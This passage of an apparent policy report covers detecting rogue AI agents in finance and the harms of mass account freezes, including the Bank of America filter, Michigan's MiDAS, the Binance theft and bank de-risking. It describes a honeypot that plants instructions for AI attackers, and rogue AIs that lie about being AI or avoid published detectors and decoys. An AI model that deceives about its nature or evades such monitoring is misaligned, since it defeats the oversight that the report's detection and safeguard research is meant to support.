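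A much simpler method is to ask whether the user is an AI. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a study of AI use in online surveys, tested three browser agents in February 2026. The Claude agent correctly named itself 33 times, called itself ChatGPT once and denied being an AI once. A bank could use such a question to identify customers' lawful agents quickly, but a rogue AI would have a strong reason to lie. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that a simple script can also pose as an agent by adopting tools made for agents, and that agents use nearly all the same routes into a website as humans and ordinary bots.

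### Looking for agents on a blockchain

A stablecoin issuer sees transactions but not users' mouse movements, as does anyone who searches blockchains for the "signatures" of AI activity that Marino and Juels hope to find.

*Population-Calibrated Graph Screening* (Korolev, 2026) describes a commercial system that scores 835 million addresses on five networks by their transaction history and their position in the web of payments. One score estimates whether an address behaves like known criminal infrastructure, and another whether it belongs to an autonomous agent. When the system flags the top 0.1 percent of Ethereum addresses on the agent score, it catches 78.5 percent of the known agents in its test data.

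Ethereum has about 323 million addresses in this data, so flagging the top 0.1 percent means flagging about 323,000. The system caught about 7,900 of the 10,007 known agents in the test data. Nobody knows how many of the other 315,000 flagged addresses belong to agents, so Korolev avoids calling 0.1 percent a false-positive rate. A limit of 0.01 percent would flag only about 32,000 addresses but catch just 29 percent of the known agents.

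The label "agent" is also misleading. The class consists mostly of trading bots and protocol contracts, which were active on blockchains long before language models could use a wallet. Korolev created the class so that compliance staff could separate automated addresses from criminal ones. Whether a language model is making the decisions doesn't matter for that purpose, but it would matter a great deal for a freeze on suspicion of AI control.

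Public registries of agents are also an unreliable source of labels for training detectors. ERC-8004 is a standard that lets agents register on a blockchain, where others can look them up and rate them. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that these agents mostly work off the blockchain and leave little trace on it. On Ethereum, 24.2 percent of the descriptions the paper classified had nothing to do with an agent, another 49.3 percent were generic or vague, and only 15.7 percent stated a concrete function. A detector trained on these entries would learn from many accounts that may not belong to agents.

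### A honeypot for AI attackers

In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) of the research group Palisade made an early attempt to count the AI agents among criminals. They set up servers that looked easy to break into and hid instructions on them for language models. One instruction was to send back a particular command before continuing with the task. An ordinary attack script would not respond to it. A person might follow it but would need several seconds to read it and type an answer, while the test agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds.

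In about three months the servers recorded 8,130,731 attempts, of which eight looked like possible AI agents. Even eight was probably too high, because one of the two cases that Reworr and Volkov describe in detail often took more than ten seconds between commands, which they think points to a human who happened to follow the instructions. Speed alone couldn't identify AI agents, since most ordinary bots also answered in under 1.7 seconds.

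Eight in eight million is not a reliable base rate for rogue AI. The honeypot counted only agents that followed its instructions, so it may have missed others. The count also dates from a time when few people had capable agents. And an AI agent that attacks a server may be working for a criminal rather than acting on its own.

*Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes two later, more elaborate decoys. One adds fake files and services to suit what the attacker has done so far, and the other gains access to the attacker's own machine. Some experimental attack agents now skip any server they suspect is a honeypot, and a capable rogue AI could presumably avoid a bait account in the same way.

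### Tracing coins to an owner

Investigators trace tainted funds by following known criminal money. Bitcoin's ledger shows only addresses, and one person can own thousands of them, so investigators first try to work out which addresses have the same owner. A Bitcoin payment can draw on several addresses at once, and in the most common method, the multi-input rule, investigators assume that the payer controls all of them. They also look for change. If an address holds more than the payment requires, the remainder usually goes to a new address belonging to the payer.

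These rules produce a cluster of addresses but don't identify its owner. According to *Argumentation Schemes for Blockchain Deanonymization* (2023), the most useful discovery is usually that a cluster belongs to a crypto exchange, because the police can then ask the exchange for its customer's details. Clustering can go wrong when several people deliberately combine their payments into one transaction, called a CoinJoin, because the multi-input rule would wrongly treat them as one owner. Names also come from tags, labels that investigators and companies attach to addresses and often share. *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* (2019) warns that an unreliable or planted tag can cast suspicion on innocent people.

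For years there was little independent evidence on how well such detection works. *Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025) compared the labels of Chainalysis, the market leader, with the records of three criminal services that the police had seized: BestMixer, which disguised the origin of coins, and the illegal marketplaces Hansa Market and Wall Street Market. *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity* (Marrinan, 2026) gives the results for each service.

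| Service | Addresses Chainalysis identified | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| BestMixer | 25% | 0.01% |
| Hansa Market | 79% | 0.15% |
| Wall Street Market | 95% | 0.11% |

Chainalysis missed three quarters of BestMixer's addresses but very rarely attributed an address to the wrong service. This is probably the most reliable accuracy result discussed here, because the records came from the services themselves, but it covers only three services and one company's labels. When Lubbertsen and colleagues added a second company's data, they found it difficult to generalize.

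*How Reliable Is the Multi-Input Heuristic for Bitcoin Address Clustering* (Müller, Elsner and colleagues, 2026) tested the multi-input rule against lists of addresses that European crypto companies must report by law. Among the reported addresses, the rule never merged addresses from different companies, and it found 71 percent of the pairs that belonged to the same company. But one large company accounted for much of this success, and the clusters also contained many addresses that were on none of the lists. When the team assessed whole clusters, precision fell to 0.36 and the share of correct links found fell to 0.44, and for some companies the rule failed almost completely.

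The two studies are compatible. Müller and colleagues tested the bare rule, while Chainalysis sells a finished product. Marrinan explains that the leading companies publish only labels in which they have very high confidence. This caution keeps false positives down but leaves many criminal addresses unlabeled. An issuer or exchange that relied on the bare rule in the first hours after a theft could get much worse results than those in the table.

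*Ghost Clusters* measured only whether an address belonged to a particular service. Someone who later received coins from that address may have done nothing wrong, so freezes could cut off many innocent people from their money even if the error rate in attribution is low.

Much of this evidence also applies poorly to AI agents. They pay mostly in stablecoins, which circulate mainly on networks such as Ethereum. An ordinary transfer on these networks has only one sender, so the multi-input rule does not apply, and Korolev's system uses other patterns instead. At its 0.1 percent limit, the system flagged 40 of 68 cases that later appeared on official lists. However, it scored them all from one fixed snapshot of the data, so the result does not show that it would have flagged them in advance.

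Tracing also has to start from a known crime. Investigators could trace money that a rogue AI had stolen, but an AI that earned its money by selling services would leave no theft to trace. If the trail led to an exchange, the exchange would give the police a customer's name. That customer might be someone whose identity the AI had used, and who could then become the suspect.

### Bank alerts and suspicious activity reports

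Banks run software that raises an alert when a customer's transactions look unusual, and staff then review the alerts. People in the industry often say that about 95 percent of money-laundering alerts are false. This figure is best treated as an unverified estimate, because it is hard to use without knowing which banks and years it covers and what counted as false.

The figure would be easy to misread even if it were accurate. An alert usually counts as false when a reviewer closes it without reporting the customer, but the reviewer's decision doesn't prove whether the customer was innocent or guilty. The figure is also a share of alerts, not customers, so it doesn't mean that banks wrongly suspect 95 percent of the people they monitor. If it were right, one alert in 20 would be worth reporting. That is more precise than the loose test in the invented example, because that test looked for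 something far rarer than money laundering.

The evidence is better for the reports that remain after staff have reviewed the alerts. In Britain, the Home Office asked the Law Commission of England and Wales, an independent body that recommends legal reforms, to examine the reporting system. According to the Commission's *Anti-money laundering*, enforcement agencies were struggling with many low-quality reports. The Commission reviewed a sample of hundreds of suspicious activity reports, according to a summary by the law firm Debevoise (2019).

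The law requires only that the person filing a report have a suspicion, but 15 percent of the sampled reports did not meet this low standard, according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq. Extrapolating from the sample gives 4,121 unnecessary reports between October 2015 and March 2017.

The 15 percent apparently applies only to requests for consent, which banks can send to the authorities before they go ahead with a suspicious transaction. Banks made almost 27,500 of these requests in the same period, according to Hearty (2018), in *Criminals “slipping through the net” due to low-quality money laundering reports*. Fifteen percent of that is about 4,100, which matches the extrapolation. Consent requests made up only about 5 percent of all reports in the year to March 2018 (22,691 of 463,938), according to Simmons & Simmons' *Suspicious Activity Reports* (2019). But they are the most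 relevant reports for freezes, because the customer's transaction has to wait for an answer.

The share of these reports that concerned innocent customers was probably higher than 15 percent, because the Commission's figure counts only reports that gave too little ground for suspicion. The other 85 percent met the legal test for suspicion, but some of those suspicions may still have been wrong.

Human review doesn't remove all the weak cases, partly because of incentives. The summary on Mondaq attributes many poor reports to confusion about the rules and to fear of prosecution for failing to report. Banks were filing "defensive" reports to protect themselves, much as Takáts's model predicts. Compliance staff have decades of experience with money laundering but none with rogue AI, so their first reports about it would probably be worse.

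### Nothing to measure rogue control against

Payments alone don't show whether an agent is acting outside its principal's authority, because that depends on what the principal told it to do. Bankers say they cannot tell authorized agents from rogue ones.

Researchers have faced a similar problem on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, when trying to tell which agents were acting on their own and which had a human steering them. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used the timing of posts, treating regular intervals as a sign of an autonomous agent and very irregular ones as a sign that a person had stepped in. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that 99 of the 100 most active agents acted at irregular intervals, often less than a minute apart, and took this pattern as strong evidence of automation.

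The studies don't directly contradict each other, since *The Moltbook Illusion* used only posts, while *Form Without Function* also counted comments, which tend to come in bursts. But neither could check its interpretation against a list of agents known to be acting alone. If a bank adopted one of these rules, it would treat irregular payments as evidence for or against AI control, depending on which study's rule it used.

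Correctly detecting that an AI controls an account would not show that the AI is rogue. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that Moltbook's agents follow files in which their human creators set out beliefs, personality and rules for posting. An agent that spreads spam without anyone directing it at the time may be following its creator's written instructions.

To measure how well a detector finds rogue-controlled accounts, researchers would need a set of accounts known to be under rogue control and another set known to be lawful. No set of rogue-controlled accounts exists, because nobody has publicly confirmed a single such account.

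Simulated rogue AIs could fill part of the gap. Korolev trained artificial adversaries to move money and found that their behavior exposed a blind spot in the deployed system. But a simulation contains only the tricks that its designers allow for or that its training produces. A real rogue AI might behave quite differently, and it might study the published detectors first. A bank could start measuring false positives now by running a detector on the accounts of customers who have declared their agents, but it would still have no way to find out how many rogue accounts the detector misses.

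## Mass freezes triggered by automated or hasty suspicion

Banks, governments and crypto companies have several times frozen or seized the money of thousands of people at once, sometimes on very weak evidence. The targets were people, not AIs, but the records show how long innocent customers waited to get their money back, which accuracy tests don't measure.

### Bank of America's fraud filter

During the pandemic, twelve American states paid unemployment and other benefits through Bank of America prepaid debit cards. California's cards had only a magnetic stripe, although the bank had put chips in its other debit cards since 2014. Thieves stole tens of millions of dollars from the accounts, according to the *Order Granting Class Plaintiffs' Motion for Class Certification* (2025) from the US District Court for the Southern District of California. The bank also believed some people were reporting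 thefts that never happened.

When a cardholder reports a theft, US law requires the bank to investigate. Bank of America's staff used to compare the place of the withdrawal with the cardholder's home, look at cash machine footage or call the cardholder. Theft reports surged in the summer of 2020, and on September 28 the bank replaced these steps with an automated filter. According to the *Consent Order* (2022), a settlement between the bank and the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the bank denied the claim and froze the account if a report met any of the filter's three indicators.

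So the customer's own report of a theft led to the freeze. One indicator covered withdrawals made with a PIN, so every report of a theft at a cash machine set it off. Because honest and dishonest claimants triggered it equally, it had a likelihood ratio of one among people who made such reports and gave the bank no information beyond the claim itself.

In an internal presentation that September, the bank acknowledged that finding the real fraud would take a detailed review of specific accounts, which "given the volume, is unmanageable".

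The filter alone decided claims from more than 100,000 cardholders. About 188,000 claims came from people who, by the order's definition, wrongly lost their claim and then their access to the account. This figure is not a false positive rate, because it excludes people the bank rightly suspected. Nobody separated the two groups at the time, and who belongs in each is still disputed. In June 2026 the bank argued that new evidence of benefits fraud had made the case impossible to try as a class action (Perera, 2026, *BofA Says Fraud Findings Doom Calif. Benefit Card Classes*).

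Customers went weeks, and in some cases months, without their benefits. Frozen accounts could not receive new payments, so people lost access to their current income as well as their savings. The CFPB found that some customers missed phone and utility bills, and some faced eviction, foreclosure or car repossession.

According to the dates in the court order, five of the nine named plaintiffs had their accounts frozen for four weeks or more. From March 18, 2021, the bank "blocked" accounts instead of freezing them. A block still stopped every transaction but let customers prove their identity directly to the bank.

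| Plaintiff | Days frozen | Further days blocked | Days from reporting the theft to a refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 91 | 28 | 164 |
| Koole | 77 | 18 | 96 |
| McClure | 55 | – | 57 |
| Rivera | 41 | 33 | 140 |
| Yuan | 28 | – | 56 |

People who sue are unlikely to be typical, and these may be some of the worse cases. But the bank eventually refunded all nine plaintiffs, in most cases after they had gone to court. A claims representative told one of them, Willrich, that baseless denials were a known problem and that no human had ever looked at his claim.

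The process for unfreezing an account was badly designed. Until March 2021 the bank generally sent Californians whose accounts were frozen to the state's Employment Development Department to verify their identity again. The only exception was for customers whose complaints reached the bank's executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the press. The department had about 1,400 staff for an average of 6.7 million calls a week in July 2020, and in August it answered and resolved 1 percent of its calls. The bank was in constant contact with the department that summer but did not tell it about the filter.

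Many people did not know what had happened to their accounts. The bank's denial letters did not mention the freeze. The bank froze McClure's account on December 17, but the letter McClure received about the freeze was dated February 1.

The filter is hard to defend even as an emergency measure, for two further reasons. First, the bank applied it retroactively to more than 11,000 claims that its own staff had already investigated and paid, and took the money back. It thus relied on a weak automated test over better evidence. Second, a fault kept flagged accounts open from October 4 to December 2, and the bank froze them on about December 17, after it noticed. By then a fraudster would have had weeks to empty the account, so the freeze could do little except stop future benefits, while an honest customer lost access to everything in the account a week before Christmas.

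The bank was dealing with a real wave of fraud. In a court filing, it described "perhaps the largest epidemic of consumer financial fraud in U.S. history", according to American Banker's *BofA seeks to dismiss COVID-era unemployment fraud claims*. One of the bank's witnesses cited a California State Auditor estimate of nearly $10.4 billion in fraudulent claims. But most of that fraud was committed by people who should never have received benefits, and a filter that reacted to reports of theft was a poor way to find them.

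Hmm, the redress came slowly and in several parts.

The California cardholders won a court injunction in mid-2021 that barred the bank from using the filter. In July 2022 the CFPB fined the bank $100 million, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, fined it another $125 million, according to JD Supra's *CFPB Fines Large National Bank*. The fines went to the government, but the bank also had to refund wrongly denied claims, pay customers a lump sum for the time their accounts were frozen, and let them apply for more if they could document larger losses. The bank settled without admitting or denying the findings.

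The review of customers' losses was still going on in October 2024. In August 2026, a judge sent the claims of more than 100,000 Californians to trial, including claims for punitive damages (Daily Journal, *Bank of America to face trial over California EDD debit card fraud*, 2026). Some claimants have now waited almost six years.

JD Supra's *CFPB Orders National Bank to Pay Nearly $21 Million For Alleged Misconduct* describes a case similar to Bank of America's. A Minneapolis-based bank allegedly widened its criteria for freezes in the summer of 2020 and wrongly froze the benefit cards of tens of thousands of people. It settled with the CFPB in December 2023.

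### Michigan's MiDAS system

Michigan's unemployment agency went beyond freezing funds. It used a computer system, MiDAS, to accuse people of fraud, then seized their wages and tax refunds to collect the supposed debt.

Michigan had strong reasons to look for fraud. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) recounts that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010. The state's auditor also found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years. The agency was under pressure for missing fraud, and Michigan's penalties, at four times the disputed amount, were the highest in the country. A false accusation could therefore bring in money until someone successfully challenged it.

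MiDAS made fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. The often-quoted error rate of 93 percent comes from an early review of only some of the cases. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the fuller count, covering 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed.

| How the agency reached the finding | Cases | Share reversed on review |
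|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

If the review was right, the fully automated findings had a precision of 15 percent. By the formula for the evidentiary threshold, acting on such a finding is worthwhile only if the benefit of catching a real fraudster is more than about 5.7 times the harm of punishing an innocent person. The benefit is unlikely to be that large when it consists of a few thousand dollars in recovered payments and the harm can include losing a home.

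Adding an investigator helped, but the agency still reversed nearly half of the findings that involved one. This suggests that a person who starts from a computer's accusation will often wrongly confirm it. The comparison doesn't measure the exact effect of human review, since the agency may have referred different kinds of cases to investigators.

The agency said, however, that in most of the reversed cases people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. In others, the employer had reported wages for a whole quarter, and the agency later found that the person had not earned them in the weeks they claimed benefits.

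So MiDAS may have been adequate at finding discrepancies but very bad at inferring intent from them. A detector for rogue AI could easily fail in the same way if it correctly found an unusual payment and the bank treated it as proof that the agent was rogue.

Officials should have known about the system's data problem more than a year before they stopped letting the system run without human checks, according to records described by Government Technology. Carr writes that when people challenged the accusations against them, lawyers discovered that neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence. By then some of the accused had lost homes and cars or gone bankrupt, and some were still failing credit checks years later.

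The agency finished its review in August 2017 and began refunding more than $20.8 million. Someone accused in MiDAS's first month could have waited almost four years. A class action seeking compensation for the wider harm began in 2015 and led to a $20 million settlement, which a judge approved in January 2024.

Relatively few people benefited from the settlement. The agency had initially estimated that more than 40,000 people were affected, but the Michigan Supreme Court limited the case to those who first had money seized on or after March 9, 2015. That left 8,205 people, of whom 3,206 filed claims, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024). They received an average of $1,923 for their economic losses and another $1,139 each. Another 969 awards for hardships such as eviction and bankruptcy averaged $4,131.

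### Merchants paid with stolen money

Bank of America and Michigan suspected people because of something in those people's own records, but people in Thailand and India have lost access to their accounts because of what somebody else did with money before it reached them.

In 2025, Thai merchants had their accounts frozen after receiving money traced to scams. A merchant who sells a meal or a phone cannot know where the customer's money came from. Thailand later replaced these account freezes with holds on the suspect sum.

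Indian police have had banks freeze accounts several transfers away from a fraud. Courts there have pushed for banks to freeze only the suspect sum instead of the whole account. In 2023, in *Dr Sajeer v. Reserve Bank of India*, the High Court of Kerala told banks to limit the freezes on the petitioners' accounts to the amounts the police had named.

Holding only the suspect money, instead of freezing the whole account, matters most to a business that takes many small payments. Suppose a shop has $20,000 in its account and one customer has paid it $80 of stolen money. Freezing the account ties up 250 times the suspect amount and may stop the shop from paying its staff. Holding only the $80 protects the victim's claim just as well, and the shop can stay open while somebody works out who should have the money.

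Holding a single sum would be less useful against a rogue AI that owned the whole account, because the AI could spend the rest. But it would be a suitable measure for the accounts of the AI's suppliers and customers, who are most like the Thai merchants.

### Frozen stablecoins

Stablecoin issuers routinely freeze addresses. BlockSec's *Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk and Treasury Security Management Whitepaper* counts 962 addresses, holding $228 million, that Tether froze in the 30 days to April 8, 2026. It does not estimate how many of these freezes were mistakes. BlockSec sells services to companies that fear such freezes, so it has an interest in making the risk look large.

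A business can come under suspicion for accepting an ordinary payment, because stolen coins may pass through several addresses before reaching it. If the business moves the coins into its main wallet, the suspicion can extend to the whole wallet. Checking the customer's address against a public sanctions list may not help, because the lists are incomplete and the problem may lie several transfers back. Tether's terms let it freeze tokens whenever it considers this prudent, which is a much looser standard than a court order.

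### The Binance theft

The freezes after the Binance theft of October 29, 2026 are the best argument for acting quickly. The thieves began draining the exchange's wallets just after 4 p.m. New York time and took most of the money in about 20 minutes. *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Taylor Monahan, a researcher with the security collective SEAL, contacted Tether at 4:38, and that Tether and Circle began freezing tokens less than 30 minutes later. Binance did not publicly acknowledge a "potential security issue" until 5:15, and by about 5:25 the two issuers had announced freezes of more than $2.3 billion.

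The exact total is uncertain. Some reports put Tether's share at about $975 million, far below the company's own figure. *How Circle and Tether Froze Billions From the Binance Hack* (Chowdhary, 2026) notes that nobody has reconciled the two.

The issuers acted before anyone knew who the thieves were. Three blockchain analytics firms later attributed the theft to a North Korean group, but at the start of November neither Binance nor the police had publicly done so. The thieves' identity hardly mattered for this freeze, because the issuers only needed to know that the coins were stolen, and they could see them leaving Binance's wallets. A freeze aimed at a rogue AI would depend on knowing who or what controls the money.

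A mistaken freeze would also have done relatively little harm. At 4:38 there was still some chance that Binance was moving its own reserves. If it was, the frozen money belonged to one large company, and the issuers could have phoned it and released the funds the same evening. The evidence was strong, the possible loss was in the billions and an error was easy to reverse, so the freeze comfortably passes the threshold.

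Most of what the issuers froze would probably have been lost if they had acted more slowly. A thief can quickly swap stablecoins for ether or bitcoin, which no issuer can freeze. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) cites an estimate by the analytics firm TRM Labs that the attackers still held about $2.4 billion in those two currencies two days later. Binance reported on November 3 that about $2.85 billion of the $6.34 billion affected, or 45 percent, had been frozen or intercepted.

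Freezing the money was much faster than returning it. SecurityWeek's *FBI Says US Seized $1.2 Billion Worth of Cryptocurrency Stolen From Binance* (2026) reports that the FBI had seized more than $1.2 billion of the stolen cryptocurrency by November 12. Ten days later, Binance still would not confirm how much it had received back, according to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026). Binance is a rich company with an obvious claim to the money, whereas a small business that had accepted some of the stolen coins in good faith would have a weaker claim and less help.

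Reporters mostly warn that freezes could hit such innocent holders, without documenting particular ones. That is weak evidence that there were few of them. The freezes came so soon that the coins had little time to reach strangers, which is another advantage of speed. But a person with a frozen wallet may not want to tell a reporter that it contained stolen money. The clearest collateral harm came from Binance, which suspended deposits and withdrawals and had not restored them by November 1, so its customers could not withdraw even money that the thieves had never touched.

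The theft also led to early talk of AI. The attackers had used a compromised employee's computer and Binance's internal AI tool to reach two of its engineers. The day after the theft, Fox Business published *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026). But Binance said its investigation did not establish that an AI had planned or carried out the theft on its own, and the analytics firm Elliptic found no evidence that AI agents had made the decisions. Neither statement rules out an AI acting on its own. If the law had allowed broader freezes whenever someone suspected a rogue AI, officials would have been under pressure to use them within a day, because human thieves had apparently used an AI tool.

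### How suspicion spreads along payments

Tracing the money from one crime can implicate a very large number of people. Suppose a thief splits $10,000 evenly among five accounts, each of which splits its share evenly among five more, and so on. After three steps the money has reached 155 accounts, and the last 125 have received $80 each. An authority that froze every account within three transfers of the thief would mostly freeze people who had received a trivial amount of stolen money, many of whom had probably earned it by selling something.

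Thieves open many accounts of their own, so not every address on a trail belongs to a new person. Elliptic had traced the Binance money to 12,000 wallets on 11 blockchains by November 3, according to Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026), and the attackers presumably controlled many of them. It is hard to tell which wallets belong to the thieves and which belong to other people. Each further transfer makes it less likely that the recipient is guilty, so the evidence that justifies freezing the first account may be far too weak to justify freezing the fourth.

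The owner of a crypto address also can't refuse a payment. In 2022 somebody sent small sums from the sanctioned service Tornado Cash to well-known people who had not asked for them. If a rule froze every recipient of suspect money, anyone could get a competitor's wallet frozen by sending it a small amount.

AI agents could make this worse. An agent may buy data or computing power in thousands of tiny purchases a day, often from other agents, which then make purchases of their own. A bank that suspected one agent of being rogue and traced its payments could reach a large part of the agent economy within hours, and nearly all the businesses it found would be honest.

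### Why review lags behind freezing

Software can freeze an account in a fraction of a second, but a person may need an hour to check whether the freeze was right. At that rate, reviewing the 188,000 claims in the Bank of America case would take about 94 people a year.

Institutions often use automatic freezes because they have too few reviewers. Bank of America adopted its filter because it considered detailed review unmanageable, so it had nobody ready to correct the filter's mistakes. It then left much of that work to a state agency that was already overwhelmed.

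These delays grow quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter freezes 1,000 accounts a day and staff can review 200. After 30 days, 24,000 accounts are waiting, and the next customer whose account is frozen will wait 120 days. If staff could review all 1,000, nobody would wait much more than a day, even though the filter would be no more accurate.

A longer wait also raises the threshold. At the earlier example's $200 a day, with B at $1 million, the threshold is 0.04 percent for a two-day wait and about 2.3 percent for a 120-day wait, so the loose test would be good enough for the short freeze but not for the long one. An authority therefore needs to know how many cases its staff can review before it sets its threshold, and each extra account it freezes lengthens the wait for everyone behind it.

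Incentives add to the delay. Customers bore most of the harm from Bank of America's freezes until regulators stepped in, and Michigan was collecting money from the people it had accused. Bank of America made an exception for complaints that reached its executives, which suggests it could release accounts faster when a delay was likely to embarrass it.

A simple safeguard would be to freeze no more accounts than staff can review within a few days, starting with the strongest cases. The rest would stay open under closer monitoring. Some accounts that should have been frozen would stay open, but the authority would have to choose its targets more carefully than Bank of America did with its filter. A business whose agent had done nothing wrong would also have someone to contact.

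## Studies of banks dropping whole groups of customers

Bank of America and Michigan's unemployment agency acted against people because of something in their records, even when that evidence was weak. A bank can also decide that a whole type of customer isn't worth having and turn away honest customers along with dishonest ones. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FACT SHEET* (2023) describes this practice, called de-risking, as dropping or restricting broad categories of customers instead of managing the risks of each one.

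De-risking is milder than a freeze because customers normally get their balance back when a bank closes their account. But economists have measured its effects on honest businesses much more carefully than anyone has measured the effects of freezes. The incentives behind de-risking could also shape how banks treat businesses that use AI agents.

### Why a bank turns away honest customers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two money-transfer firms have accounts at the same bank. Each year, each firm has a one in 10,000 chance of laundering money without the bank catching it, and regulators would fine the bank $15 million if that happened.

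| | Small firm | Larger firm |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's yearly income from the account | $3,000 | $30,000 |
| Yearly cost of checking the customer | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| Expected fine | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Bank's result | −$500 | $24,500 |

The bank keeps the larger firm and drops the small one, although both are equally likely to be honest. More evidence of the small firm's honesty may not save its account, because gathering evidence costs money. Even an extra check that removed the risk completely would save the account only if it cost less than $1,000.

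The bank gives up $1,000 a year, before fines, when it drops the small firm. The firm may lose its whole business, but that loss doesn't appear in the bank's accounts. A similar imbalance leads banks in Takáts's model to report too many customers.

In 2014 Standard Chartered told thousands of small businesses in the United Arab Emirates that it would close their accounts within a month, according to the South China Morning Post's *Financial Stability Board chronicles the demise of correspondent banking*.

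### The retreat of correspondent banks

The best evidence on de-risking comes from correspondent banking, in which one bank holds an account for a foreign bank and makes payments for it. An exporter in Bosnia usually needs such an arrangement to be paid by a buyer in New York, because their banks rarely hold accounts with each other.

In *On the global retreat of correspondent banks*, Rice and von Peter (2020) used data from SWIFT, the messaging network behind most cross-border payments. They found that the number of active correspondents fell by 20 percent between 2011 and 2018, even though the value of payments grew.

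In a 2017 survey that Rice and von Peter cite, about 40 percent of banks said they had ended relationships because of a change in business strategy. About a third said the relationships were no longer profitable, because of the required checks or for other economic reasons, and 22 percent mentioned compliance or reputation.

Borchert, De Haas and colleagues (2023), in *Broken Relationships*, asked banks that depend on correspondents for their foreign payments why correspondents had ended relationships. They got full answers from 91 banks in 28 economies. The most common explanation, at 37 percent, was that the business didn't justify the cost of extra checks, followed by stricter enforcement of money-laundering rules at 32 percent. Only 3 percent thought lower demand from their own customers was an important reason. These banks were partly guessing at other banks' motives, but their answers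 fit what the correspondents said.

Rice and von Peter argue that the retreat was selective. Countries that the Financial Action Task Force, the international standard-setter on money laundering, had repeatedly listed as high-risk lost about 20 percentage points more of their correspondents. Countries with a reputation for corruption also lost more. This partly vindicates the banks, but de-risking can also cut off careful customers in a risky group, such as a well-run bank in a badly run country, and national averages can't show how often that happened.

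### What happened to exporters

Borchert and colleagues then followed exporters in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey from 2011 to 2020, which included a sharp rise in American fines around 2014. They compared firms in towns where at least one bank branch had lost a correspondent with similar firms in towns where none had. The main sample contained 23,751 firms. The comparison measures the effect on a town's exporters in general, because it included firms whether or not they were customers of the affected bank.

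Firms in the affected towns were 3.8 percentage points less likely to export right after the loss, and 35.2 points less likely four years later. After two years their export revenue was 53.2 percent lower than that of the comparison firms. They sold more at home, but not enough to make up for the lost export revenue. Their workforce was 3.3 percent smaller within a year and 11.8 percent smaller after four years.

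The largest of these numbers should be read with some caution. A simpler regression in the same paper estimates that the likelihood of exporting fell by 11.2 points for a firm whose industry was otherwise unaffected. One of the two main statistical methods also found that firms in the affected towns had been doing slightly better beforehand, which weakens the comparison a little. When the team linked firms to their own main banks instead of to every bank in town, exports still fell, but the estimates of job losses became imprecise. The effect on exports seems to be negative, but its size after four years is much less certain.

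Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues find in a later version of their paper, due to appear in the *Review of Financial Studies*, that small and medium-sized firms were especially affected and that some firms closed.

Regulators punished large international banks, which then dropped local banks to avoid further fines. These exporters lost a way to receive money as a result, without anyone having to suspect them of anything. Even exporters in unaffected towns became slightly less likely to export when many others in their industry had lost this way to receive money. Borchert and colleagues suggest that some foreign buyers moved all their purchases to another country.

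Tougher enforcement doesn't always do this much damage. In *The Weight of Compliance*, Agca, Slutzky and Zeume studied the United States, where compliance costs rose most for small banks. In counties more exposed to money laundering, small banks shrank but large ones expanded, total lending did not fall relative to other counties, and small establishments grew. Rice and von Peter also cite a World Bank survey of eight emerging economies, which found limited economy-wide effects because local banks and money-transfer firms managed with fewer, sometimes costlier, correspondent banks.

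Whether another bank will take the customer probably matters most. In many American counties, a large bank was ready to do so. Correspondent banking is far more concentrated. Borchert and colleagues note that the five largest US banks hold 92 percent of US trade finance claims. If all five make the same calculation, a customer that one rejects may be unable to find another bank.

### Britain's 140,000 closed accounts

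In February 2024 the British Parliament's Treasury Committee reported in *New de-banking figures show more than 140,000 business accounts closed* (2024) that eight banks had closed 2.7 percent of their small-business accounts in a year. The Press and Journal gives the count as 141,620 out of about 5.3 million.

Not all of the 140,000 closures were cases of de-risking. According to The Independent's *More than 140,000 businesses debanked by major lenders over past year*, HSBC closed more than 26,000 of the accounts, about two thirds of them because they were dormant or because of the customer's "financial viability". Lloyds and NatWest said that concerns about financial crime and fraud explained the vast majority of their closures.

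The UK Parliament's *Small businesses are facing 'needlessly tougher' circumstances* reports that banks attributed at least 4,214 account closures, about 3 percent of the total, to "risk appetite", a bank's general policy on which risks it will accept. This is the closest category to de-risking in the figures, but only three banks used it. Another bank could have closed a pawnbroker's account because it distrusts pawnbrokers and recorded the reason as financial crime. The committee did hear that banks had closed or refused accounts because a business worked in defense, pawnbroking or amusement machines. The number of de-risked businesses could therefore be many times 4,214, or lower if banks made some of the 4,214 closures after looking carefully at the customer.

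Complaints give another rough indication. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British customers and financial firms, upheld 36 percent of debanking complaints in its latest year, compared with 27 percent or less in each of the previous three years, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Treasury Committee publishes information from FOS showing increase in debanking complaints* (2024). Complaints about closures involving financial crime concerns or politically exposed people had almost tripled since 2020/21. The share upheld is not an error rate for closures, because most customers never complain to the ombudsman and a bank can lose a case for badly handling a closure it had good reason to make.

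### Profit or politics

The US Treasury's 2023 de-risking strategy concluded that banks drop groups of customers mainly because of profitability. This motive is hard to separate from fear of penalties. Davis Polk's *Treasury Department publishes its first de-risking strategy* explains that the Treasury counted compliance costs and the staff needed to meet legal duties as part of profitability. The Treasury also said that the crime risks associated with money-transfer firms, charities and foreign banks typically play a key part in these decisions.

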